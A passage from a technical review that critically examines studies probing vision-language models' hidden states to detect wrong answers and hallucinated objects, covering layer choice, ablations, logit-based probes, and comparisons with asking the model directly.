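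Three details make the two highest probe scores less convincing. First, the test set is a fifth of 1,000 questions, so Qwen2-VL would have only about 25 wrong answers among the 200. Second, the scores aren't reported separately for "yes" and "no" answers, so the probes may succeed partly by detecting which word the model answered. Third, the best-layer probe for LLaVA scored 0.956, but another comparison in the same paper gives 0.620 for a linear probe on LLaVA's final layer, the layer the researchers recommend as a starting point. The gap might exist because the 0.956 came from a neural network probe, which the companion paper describes alongside a linear one. In that case, the score wouldn't show that correctness corresponds to a direction in LLaVA's hidden states.

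The low scores for answer probability may also depend on which answers were tested. Wang, Jin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.933 for answer probability on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they tested both "Yes" and "No" as answers to every question. A model that usually answers correctly gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one, so this score partly measures the model's accuracy. Mann and colleagues tested only the answers the model chose, so they had to separate its correct answers from its mistakes.

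Mann and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the correct answer's score minus that of its strongest competitor. In LLaVA, this margin stayed near zero up to layer 16, began to emerge around layer 21 and was largest at layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero. Zhang and colleagues saw the answer form earlier, about halfway through the layers. Capitalization may partly explain the difference, because Mann and colleagues tracked standard answer tokens such as "Yes", while Zhang and colleagues found that the lower-case form appears first.

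Feed-forward networks contributed 82% of the margin's growth at the layer where LLaVA's right and wrong answers were furthest apart. The figure was 48% for PaliGemma and 68% for Qwen2-VL. The margin can't be used as a detector in practice because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

### What happens when part of a layer is removed?

Ablation is one way to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers remove part of the hidden state and let the model carry on. Mann and colleagues set individual coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons, to zero:

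| Model and layer | Coordinates removed | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, last of 32 | 5 chosen by a probe | 200 | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, last of 32 | 5 at random | 200 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| PaliGemma, 16th of 18 | 10 chosen by a probe | 100 | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| PaliGemma, 16th of 18 | 1,000 of 2,048 at random | 100 | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 26th of 28 | 10 chosen by a probe | 100 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
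| Qwen2-VL, 26th of 28 | 2,000 of 3,584 at random | 100 | 55.0% | 57.0% |

LLaVA's accuracy fell mostly on questions that asked it to identify objects, where it dropped from 100% to 91.7%. Mann and colleagues concluded that LLaVA depends on a fragile bottleneck in its last layers, while PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL spread the same information widely.

The evidence for this contrast is weak. A loss of 2 points on 200 questions is a net change of four answers. If no other answers improved, the 8.3 points correspond to at most four mistakes on 48 object questions. Even four changes in the same direction aren't statistically significant (two-sided sign test, *p* = 0.125). Removing any one of the five coordinates had no effect. The companion paper calls the combined effect moderate and describes the coordinates as contributors to reliability, not its sole cause.

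The ablations also differed between models. Nobody removed half of LLaVA's coordinates, so it might have survived that as well. LLaVA's ablation was at the last layer, followed only by normalisation and the output layer, while PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL each had two more layers in which to recover. Qwen2-VL also started at 55% accuracy, which is close to chance if the questions were mostly yes/no, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Skipping the feed-forward network in its 26th layer raised accuracy by 5 points, which suggests that a 100-question test is noisy.

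Redundancy could still explain part of the resilience. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a text model, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation when single heads were removed, though it was incomplete and varied from head to head. A model may therefore have been using a part even if removing it causes only a small drop.

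Information can also survive without repair if it is spread over many coordinates. Suppose each of Qwen2-VL's 3,584 coordinates adds a little to the lead of "Yes" over "No". Removing 2,000 at random leaves 44% of the lead on average, and the model still answers "Yes". The answer would also stay the same if the model had never used the removed coordinates.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that setting a component to zero can push it well outside its usual range. If a coordinate's value is normally far from zero, zeroing it may therefore lower accuracy by creating an abnormal state, and not just by removing information. A fairer comparison would replace the same share of coordinates with their average values, at the same relative depth in all three models, and use many more questions that the models normally answer correctly. Mann and colleagues suggest activation patching, which replaces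 part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run. For example, swapping in values from a run on a photograph with a dog could show whether they change a "No" to a "Yes".

### Do the published peaks conflict?

The best layer varies between studies, but the studies also try to predict different things. *CLOSE* (2026) looks for hallucinated objects in captions, and *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for errors in the written reasoning of text-only models.

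| Study | What the detector predicts | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| *CLOSE* | whether an object in a caption is hallucinated | 40–60% |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | whether the coming answer will contain a hallucination | often 75% |
| Mann and colleagues | whether the model's answer is right | 89–100% (recommended starting layers) |
| *Streaming Hallucination Detection* | whether written reasoning contains errors | 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, 71% in Qwen2.5-7B |

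Some of the variation comes from which token the probe reads. In a caption, the object's name is part of the input from the first layer, so the model can compare it with the image as soon as the visual information arrives. TruthPrInt, another detector for captions, uses layer 16. At the end of a question, the model still has to form an answer, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it does this around the middle layers. A probe that predicts errors from the model's choice of answer would therefore have to read a layer after that point.

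Some peaks are also so flat that the best layer scores barely higher than nearby layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell only from 0.867 at layer 20 to 0.848 at layer 26. Kogilathota and colleagues' scores were similarly flat over the later layers.

### Layer dependence in text models

Text-only models allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the task and keep everything else the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of four models, using the last token of true and false statements. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

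For simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. They became accurate at much later layers for arithmetic, and also at late layers for counting. For statements that exactly two of two listed cities were in France, the probes reached an AUROC of about 1.0, perhaps because the model only had to check both cities. With three or more cities, the model had to count, and the AUROC dropped to about 0.8. By analogy, a VLM might represent the truth of "There is a dog in the picture" at an earlier layer than that of "There are three dogs in the picture", but this experiment didn't involve images.

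High accuracy in an early layer can be misleading. When Poulis and colleagues tested the probes for simple facts on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified explain why. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the other. The two-direction structure therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of its hidden states.

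The prompt also matters. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the probes' directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. So a layer and direction chosen with one prompt may be wrong for another, even if the statements are the same.

These results create a problem for a common way of choosing layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) proposes using the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. This is meant to avoid late layers, where probes transfer less predictably. But on Poulis and colleagues' simple facts, the rule would probably choose a layer around 4, where the probe fails on negation. Von Klinski and colleagues had a similar problem when ordinary validation chose layers 4 and 5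 for two lie detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. Both detectors were weak or close to chance on most tests, so the researchers used later layers for their main results.

Validation data can reveal this problem only if they include the kind of change the probe will encounter. For a VLM, they should contain negated statements, both answer words, and more than one type of question.

### Choosing a layer or head without fooling yourself

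Even with suitable validation data, the best score among many candidates is partly luck. Suppose researchers train a probe on each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads and test them all on 200 validation items, half true and half false. If none of the heads contains any information, each probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The best of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best useless probe would therefore score about 61%. On new data, it would fall back to 50%. The expected inflation depends on both the number of candidates and the number of validation items:

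| Candidates | Best useless probe, 200 items | Best useless probe, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 57% | 53% |
| 1,024 heads | 61% | 55% |

Picking the best probe also overstates accuracy when the probes do contain information. If all 1,024 had a true accuracy of 70%, the best would score about 80% on 200 items. The real inflation is smaller because the probes' scores are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers. Luck can't explain a score as high as the 83.3% that Li, Patel and colleagues reported for their best head, which would be more than nine standard deviations above chance even with only 200 items.

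Comparisons between heads and layers are especially vulnerable to chance, because there are many more heads than layers. The best head in the F1 ranking above beat the best layer by only 0.004, and having more candidates could easily produce a gap that small.

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates scores by widely varying amounts in real data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared twelve layers in each of its models and found that this choice raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models trained on brain recordings, the inflation averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output when researchers chose the layer on the test data, but did worse when they chose it on validation data. Some studies, including *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable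 from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), still report the maximum over layers.

A chosen head, like a chosen layer, therefore needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. Mann and colleagues describe a 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test data. The companion paper gives the same main AUROCs but describes an 80/20 split and doesn't mention a validation set, which leaves some doubt about how they chose the layers.

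If there are too few examples for three sets, researchers can use cross-validation to choose the layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the training data into five parts, keeps both members of each contrast pair in the same part, and picks the layer with the best average score on the held-out parts, without using the separate evaluation sets. Researchers can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer or head. The best score with shuffled labels shows how high a probe can score by chance on their data.

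Fresh test data give an unbiased estimate of the probe's accuracy at the chosen layer, but they don't show that the signal is strongest there. If layer 17 scores highest on one split of the images and layer 22 on the next, the probe may work equally well at both. Repeating the selection on several splits would show whether one layer consistently scores highest.

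## How well do the probes detect wrong answers, compared with asking the model?

A probe is worth training only if it catches errors that simpler methods miss. The simplest uses the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Researchers can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether its answer is correct, or have it answer the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. None of these methods needs labelled examples or hidden states.

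In Mann and colleagues' tests, agreement predicted errors much less well than probes on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but better than probes on PaliGemma. How well the other two baselines do depends on which probability researchers use and exactly what they ask the model.

### A probe on the scores for the first word

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *The First to Know*. In their main experiments, they trained linear probes on logits instead of hidden states. When LLaVA is about to write the first token of its answer, its output layer gives each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary a logit, and the probe takes all 32,000 logits as input.

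This amounts to a restricted probe of the final hidden state. Let **n** be the final layer's question-end state after normalisation, and *W* the output layer's matrix, which has one row per token. The logits are *W***n**, so a linear probe with weights **u** computes

**u** · (*W***n**) + *b* = (*W*ᵀ**u**) · **n** + *b*

The right-hand side is a linear probe on **n** with weights *W*ᵀ**u**. It has no access to earlier layers or other tokens. In principle it can use any direction in **n**, because the 4,096 numbers in **n** can normally be recovered from the 32,000 logits. In practice, the penalty on large weights limits its use of directions that barely change any word's logit. As the equation suggests, Zhao and colleagues found that a probe on the last layer's state at the end of the prompt usually did about as well as one on the logits, while probes on middle layers did better.

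The main tests covered three tasks:

- VizWiz contains photographs that blind people took, with their questions about them. The probe predicts whether the photograph allows an answer.
- MM-SafetyBench contains harmful requests, to which the researchers added 1,800 harmless ones. The probe separates the two.
- The deceptive questions misdescribe the image. For example, one might ask what the three cats are doing when there are two.

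The table compares the probe with prompting LLaVA-1.5-7B directly, for example by asking whether a question is answerable. The last column is for a probe that uses CLIP's vectors for the image and the question, without any language model.

| AUROC | Asking LLaVA | Probe on LLaVA's logits | Probe on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful requests | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
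| Deceptive questions | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The CLIP results make the probe's lead less impressive. A probe given only CLIP's vector for the question scored 0.92 on deceptive questions, even though whether a question misdescribes an image depends on the image. GPT-4 wrote the deceptive and normal questions from different instructions, so the probe could probably distinguish them by their wording. Zhao and colleagues themselves concluded that the datasets were biased.

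None of these tasks involves judging whether an answer is true, but an experiment on 1,000 questions from MathVista comes closest. Six VLMs answered the questions and then judged whether their own answers were correct. Probes on the first logits of either the original answer or the self-judgement predicted correctness better than the self-judgements did. However, MathVista mixes multiple-choice questions with ones that need a number or a list, so a probe could improve its predictions just by learning which formats a model often gets wrong.

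On POPE, Zhao and colleagues trained the probe to answer the questions rather than detect wrong answers. With 6,000 training questions about 1,000 images, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.0% to 90.2% on the random version and from 83.7% to 85.3% on the adversarial one. With 600 training questions, accuracy on the adversarial version was 82.8%, lower than LLaVA's own 83.7%. Part of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. LLaVA's own choice is already a linear function of the logits, since it answers "Yes" when the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is above zero, and training the probe can move that cut-off. Moving only the cut-off for LLaVA's own answers and comparing the resulting accuracy with the probe's would show how much the other words' logits contribute.

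Converting the logits into probabilities made the probes perform much worse, but taking the logarithms of those probabilities recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Almost all of the 32,000 probabilities are close to zero, so a linear probe can hardly use the differences between them. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the scores of words that the model was unlikely to write.

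### Why a word's probability is a weak signal

In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest baseline, the probability the model assigns to an object's name, on captions of MSCOCO photographs. It separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of only 0.64 for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

One reason is that this probability measures how likely a word is to come next, not how likely the object is to be in the image. After "The park has a", the model could correctly continue with "bench", "path" or "tree". A probability of 0.2 for "bench" may only mean that several words fit. A hallucinated "dog" can have a higher probability if "dog" often follows such words in the training data.

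Wu and colleagues then applied linear discriminant analysis, which resembles the corrected difference of means, to the last layer's hidden states. It separated real from hallucinated objects clearly. They concluded that the output layer largely loses this separation, and supported the claim with a measure of how strongly the output layer responds to the truth direction **v**:

|*W***v**| / (|*W*| |**v**|)

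Here |*W*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *W*. The ratio was 0.024 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.020 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as weak alignment. But a random direction in a space of *d* dimensions has a ratio of about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 for LLaVA's 4,096 dimensions and 0.017 for Qwen's 3,584. The output layer therefore responds somewhat more to the truth direction than to a typical one. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that the logits as a whole retain much information. Most of the loss probably comes from reducing them to the probability of one word.

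TruthLens, by Wu and colleagues, fine-tunes the model to signal whether an object is real through the probability of a token it practically never writes, such as the placeholder for an image. When the model is about to name an object, the training target for the logarithm of this probability is about −18 if the object is real and −28 if it is hallucinated. Both probabilities are less than one in ten million, so the token still never appears in the text. Another training term keeps the rest of the model's output close to the original.

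| AUROC | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MSCOCO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MSCOCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Objects365 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word's probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Spread of probability over all words | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GLSIM | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| TruthLens | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

GLSIM, an earlier detector, combines information from individual image patches, the whole image and the prompt. The lower scores on Objects365 show the limits of the training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on captions of 4,000 MSCOCO images, labelled for 80 kinds of object, while Objects365 covers 365.

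TruthLens isn't strictly a probe, because it changes the model. The comparison also leaves out ordinary probes trained on the same labels, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning was necessary.

The probability baseline sometimes does almost as well as TruthLens. On CLEVR, a set of questions about the attributes and positions of objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 98% of the questions right, and the probability of its answer had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for TruthLens. On SpatialMQA, a harder test of relative positions, the model's accuracy was 37%, and the AUROC was 0.60 for the probability and 0.76 for TruthLens.

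### TruthPrInt: a warning before the object's name

In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried to detect hallucinated objects before the model wrote them. They had three VLMs describe images from a collection of 3,439 and checked every object in the descriptions against a reference description of the image. Objects missing from the reference counted as hallucinated, so some of the labels are probably wrong. For MiniGPT-4, the balanced dataset had 2,716 examples each of hallucinated and real objects.

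For each object, the detector takes as input the layer-16 hidden state one token before the token that completes the object's name. In "on the grass is a dog", this is the state at "a", from which the model predicts "dog". Using the earlier state saves computation because the detector can reject "dog" before the model processes it. The detector is a neural network with about 530,000 weights, not a linear probe, although the paper uses the term "truthful direction".

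The detector's overall accuracy was modest. When Duan and colleagues classed the higher-scoring half of the examples as hallucinated and the rest as real, they misclassified more than 20% of the examples. The detector was more useful with a strict cut-off. When it flagged only 1% of real objects, it caught nearly 20% of hallucinated ones, a likelihood ratio of almost 20.

The ratio of 20 is a rough estimate. The researchers held back a fifth of the data, which for MiniGPT-4 includes about 540 real objects, so a 1% false alarm rate means only about five false alarms. They also used the held-back examples to choose the best version of the detector, which tends to inflate its score.

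### How many of the warnings are right?

The share of the detector's warnings that are right depends on how common hallucinations are. In MiniGPT-4's captions, about 10% of the object words were hallucinated. At that rate, 1,000 object words would include 100 hallucinated ones and 900 real ones. The detector would flag 20 of the hallucinated words and 9 of the real ones, so 20 of its 29 warnings, or 69%, would be right. It would miss the other 80 hallucinations.

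The same result follows from odds. Before any warning, the odds that an object word is hallucinated are 100 to 900. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives

(100/900) × 20 ≈ 2.2

Odds of 2.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 69%. The same detector with the same cut-off gives very different results if hallucinations are rarer or more common:

| Hallucinated words per 1,000 | Hallucinations flagged | Real objects flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
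|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 300 | 60 | 7 | 90% |

AUROC is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. A high score, such as the 0.93 that HALP reached on Gemma-3, is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust a warning. Users also need the error rate on their own questions and the false-alarm rate at the chosen cut-off.

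Rarity is also why Duan and colleagues apply the detector only to object words. These make up about 5.6% of the tokens in MiniGPT-4's captions, so captions containing 1,000 of them also contain roughly 17,000 other tokens. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would produce about 170 more false alarms.

### Moving the detector to another model

A detector trained on one model's hidden states may fail on another's. Duan and colleagues reduce this problem with a method called ComnHallu, which needs no labels from the new model:

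1. Collect hidden states from the training model and from the new one.
2. In each set, subtract the average and scale every state to length 1.
3. In each set, find the 64 directions along which the states vary most. Write them as the columns of two matrices, *K*<sub>train</sub> and *K*<sub>new</sub>.
4. Turn each training state into 64 numbers by multiplying it by *K*<sub>train</sub>, and train the detector on these.
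5. Turn each new state **h** into 64 numbers by calculating **h**ᵀ*K*<sub>new</sub>*K*<sub>new</sub>ᵀ*K*<sub>train</sub>, and run the detector on them.

The product in the last step keeps only the part of **h** along the new model's 64 main directions, then measures that part along the training model's directions. This can work only if the main directions contain the hallucination signal and the two models' coordinates correspond at least roughly. The correspondence is plausible for MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, because their language models all come from the Llama family.

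Duan and colleagues changed the model and the images at the same time, for example by training the detector on MiniGPT-4 and testing it on LLaVA-1.5 with MSCOCO photographs. They kept the cut-off from the original data. The detector transferred poorly without the alignment, but when they used it, false alarms remained rare compared with correct warnings.

They also report results for Qwen2-VL-7B, but the equations don't cover this case. Its hidden states have 3,584 numbers and MiniGPT-4's have 4,096, so *K*<sub>new</sub>ᵀ can't be multiplied by *K*<sub>train</sub> without an additional step.

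### Rewriting the caption

TruthPrInt uses its detector's warnings to change what the model writes. When the detector flags an object, TruthPrInt goes back to the token in the sentence that the model chose with the least confidence, replaces it with the next most likely token and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this up to five times. If every attempt still contains a flagged object, it keeps the attempt with the fewest flagged objects and replaces the flagged words with the model's second choices.

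The share of MSCOCO captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 29.5% to 16.9% for MiniGPT-4, from 19.6% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 23.6% to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. A detector that catches only a fifth of hallucinations couldn't produce drops this large. The detector probably caught more in these experiments because the cut-off on its output was 0.4, which would flag many more objects than the strict cut-off.

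The paper reports a lead of 12 to 14 percentage points over a rival method, HALC, but its own results show a lead of 8 to 10. Another method, Nullu, was 4.5 to 4.9 points behind. The choice of layer also made a large difference. With MiniGPT-4, a detector on layer 14 or 18 left hallucinations in about 10% of captions, compared with 15% for one on layer 16 in the same test.

The reason for going back to the least confident token is also doubtful. Duan and colleagues argue that low-confidence tokens tend to precede hallucinations, but their measurements show the opposite. In MiniGPT-4, the lowest confidence earlier in the sentence averaged 0.39 before hallucinated objects and 0.31 before real ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The rewriting may still work because the detector checks every new attempt, wherever the rewriting starts.

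### Asking about each object

*CLOSE*, from November 2026, compares a probe with a better-designed question. Whenever a model mentions a new object in a caption, such as a dog, the program shows the model the image again and asks, "Is there a dog in this image?" The score is the probability of "yes", which concerns only whether the dog is there, unlike the probability of "dog" in the caption. The program leaves the caption out of the question because including it lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.027.

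When later asked whether the objects they had hallucinated were in the image, the models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of them.

The probe in the study is linear and uses the hidden state at the first token of the object's name. It trains without human labels. Instead, the researchers rank every mention by four signs of hallucination:

- The hidden state changes little when a uniform grey image replaces the photograph.
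- The hidden state is unlike those of objects in other images.
- The hidden states have moved away from the main directions of the image tokens since the caption began.
- The logit lens spreads its probability over many words just before the object's name.

The method labels the riskiest 12.5% of mentions in the combined ranking as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, and leaves out the rest. The probe is trained on these provisional labels and then helps relabel the mentions for the next round. This repeats ten times. The process starts with 100 to 200 unlabelled images, but the researchers used 1,160 labelled images to choose the layers and other settings.

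| AUROC | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MSCOCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen3-VL-8B, MSCOCO | Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.918 | 0.888 |
| Asking | 0.926 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Both | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.968 | 0.949 |

Asking the model beat the probe in all four tests. For LLaVA on MSCOCO, asking also did slightly better than TruthLens, which scored 0.906 after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled images. However, the two studies used different photographs and counted objects differently. Real labels would help the probe, but perhaps not enough. On the labelled images, a linear probe trained with real labels scored 0.919 for LLaVA, while asking combined with the label-free probe scored 0.929.

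The labelled probes worked best between 41% and 64% of the way through the four models tested, but earlier and later layers scored almost as well. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the AUROC on MSCOCO was 0.898 at layer 4, 0.929 at layer 20 and 0.906 at the last layer. At layer 4, the hidden states still clustered by kind of object, so much of the probe's score there could come from learning which objects the model often hallucinates. Part of it could also come from the word's position in the caption.

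### Does the probe only repeat the model's confidence?

A probe that only repeated the model's own judgement couldn't separate real objects from hallucinated ones that had the same probability of "yes". To test this, the researchers grouped the objects LLaVA mentioned into bands with similar probabilities. Within a band, the remaining differences in probability separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the hidden states raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86.

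The probe was particularly useful for hallucinated objects that the models had confirmed when asked. Across four models and two datasets, it ranked 68% to 82% of these among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the models had confirmed. The hidden states therefore provide information about hallucinations that the stated confidence doesn't, but this information could come from the object's name rather than the image.

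The combined detector uses ranks instead of raw scores. To reject the riskiest 35% of mentions by asking alone, the cut-off for the probability of "yes" would have to be 0.75 for LLaVA but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so no single cut-off suits both. The program instead ranks each mention against earlier ones and calculates

risk = 0.7 × rank from asking + 0.3 × rank from the probe

Suppose the model's answer ranks a mention as riskier than 60% of earlier ones, and the probe ranks it as riskier than 95%. Its combined risk is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71. If the probe had ranked it at 20%, the combined risk would be 0.48. The program rejects a fixed share of mentions, those with the highest risk. For each one, it rewinds the caption to that mention and bans the object's name. It also has to catch disguised versions of the name, such as "bowel", which LLaVA wrote in one caption after the program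 had banned "bowl".

The next table shows what happened to LLaVA's captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs when the program rejected about 20% of the mentions:

| | Hallucinated objects left | Real objects lost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 431 | 0 of 1,232 | 1.00 |
| Probe only | 223 | 90 | 1.06 |
| Asking only | 210 | 76 | 1.14 |
| Both | 183 | 50 | 1.18 |

Asking the model alone removed about half of the hallucinations, and adding the probe removed 27 more while keeping 26 more real objects. Rejecting 50% of the mentions left only 19 hallucinations but also removed a third of the real objects. A separate comparison used the original captions of four models and held the number of rejections equal. Adding the probe let through 22 fewer hallucinations in total on MSCOCO (95% confidence interval 6 to 39) and 8 fewer on AMBER, though the AMBER reduction could be due to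 chance.

### The cost in labels, access and time

Asking works well for objects because a caption divides naturally into simple yes/no questions. An answer to a complicated question may not, and a probe can score it as a whole. Miyazato and colleagues tested this use with EnsemHalDet, which combines up to ten probes. They trained it on about 3,100 graded answers from CRAG-MM, a visual question-answering benchmark, and 1,384 from MMMU-Pro. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which parts of the design matter:

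| AUROC | CRAG-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.797 | 0.615 |
| Best layer, full hidden state | 0.775 | 0.657 |
| Best layer, shortened to 128 numbers | 0.863 | 0.737 |
| Several layers, shortened | 0.864 | 0.762 |

Shortening the hidden states, which limits overfitting, helped far more than combining layers. Adding attention heads raised the score on CRAG-MM to 0.874 and lowered it on MMMU-Pro to 0.748.

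Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 84% of the CRAG-MM questions wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would be right 84% of the time. Identifying the few correct answers is harder. The study compares EnsemHalDet only with other probes, so it is unclear whether asking the model or using its output probabilities would have worked as well.

The probes take almost no time to run, but extracting the hidden states can be slow. Generating an answer took 2.5 seconds on average. Saving and averaging the hidden states raised this to 4.6 seconds, and including the attention heads as well raised it to 5.2. Much of this delay depends on the software, since the probe in CLOSE added only 6% to the running time. Generating ten sampled answers one after another would take about 25 seconds.

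| Method | Labelled examples for training | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a word | none | output probabilities |
| Asking | none | probability of "yes" |
| Agreement across samples | none | text only |
| Zhao and colleagues | 200 for deceptive questions, 20,523 for VizWiz | all logits for the first token |
| Duan and colleagues | about 4,300 objects for MiniGPT-4 | hidden states and control of decoding |
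| Wu and colleagues | captions of 4,000 labelled images | weights, for fine-tuning |
| *CLOSE* | none, but 1,160 labelled images to choose settings | hidden states, probability of "yes" and control of decoding |
| Miyazato and colleagues | 1,384 to 3,100 graded answers | hidden states |

For objects in captions, asking the model is therefore the baseline for a probe to beat, and a probe is more useful alongside asking than as a replacement for it. The probe helps most when the model confidently confirms its own mistake. Training a probe makes more sense if researchers already have labels and can run the model themselves.

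### Probing one model to check another

Researchers who can't get hidden states from the model that wrote an answer can give the answer to an open model and probe that model instead. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, for the competition on marking hallucinated passages that Schwartz also entered. The answers were in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

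Qwen3-VL received the image, the question and the finished answer, with an instruction to look for hallucinations, and probes were trained on its hidden states. The initial probe was a small transformer with a linear output. The largest improvement came from letting the probe attend to a compressed version of the image tokens. This allowed the probe to compare the answer with the image directly, so its success is weaker evidence about whether Qwen3-VL had already made that comparison.

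For comparison, they used five VLMs as judges, four of them fine-tuned for the task, and counted a character as hallucinated if at least two judges marked it. This also relies on agreement, but across models instead of samples. The table averages the results over the four languages. Correlation compares the predicted probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. Overlap is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

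| | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Single judges | 0.42 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| Committee of five judges | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The probe did about as well as a typical single judge. The committee of five large models did better, but the probe needs only one run of one model. All the scores are low partly because people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Of the characters that anyone marked, 80% to 86% had a mark from only one of the three annotators.

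Ehsan and colleagues tuned the two-vote rule on the same data, which slightly favours the committee. But the committee also came first in three of the four languages on the competition's separate test set. Adding the probes to the committee didn't improve it overall, because the probes made many of the same errors as the judges. The researchers don't know whether their probes detect hallucination itself or only surface features of the text.

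## Does a truth probe built on text carry over to images?

True and false sentences are easier to collect than labelled answers about photographs, and they take less computation to process. Choi and colleagues calculate that probing 10,000 examples takes about 5.6 times as much computation in LLaVA-1.5 as in Vicuna, the text model inside it. A probe that worked on images after training only on text would therefore save a lot of effort. The language model seems to use many of the same parts for text and images. But no published experiment seems to have trained a truth probe on text alone and run it, unchanged, on a VLM's answers about images.

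### Why it might work

LLaVA-1.5 starts from a finished text model, and learning to use images barely moves that model's attention weights. Choi and colleagues measured the change with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Averaged over layers and heads, it was about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated text model. If Vicuna's and Mistral's weights are about equally large and uncorrelated, their difference is √2 times the size of either. LLaVA's weights then moved by about

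0.03 / (1.01/√2) ≈ 4%

Qwen2-VL may have moved further from its text model, Qwen2. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL's developers trained the whole model, including the language model, on 800 billion tokens of image-related data. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found that the average length of the token embeddings hardly changed from Qwen2 to Qwen2-VL (0.691 to 0.682), but rose from 0.803 to 0.897 between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Vectors can change direction without changing length, so the stable average for Qwen2-VL is only weak evidence that a truth direction survived.

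Some knowledge from text does extend to images. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs could name the broader category of a pictured object, such as "animal" for a dog. The models could do this even when their training with images had included no category names, so they must have used what the language model had learned from text. But knowing that dogs are animals is different from representing whether a particular claim about a photograph is true.

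### Three separate claims

"The probe carries over" can mean three things:

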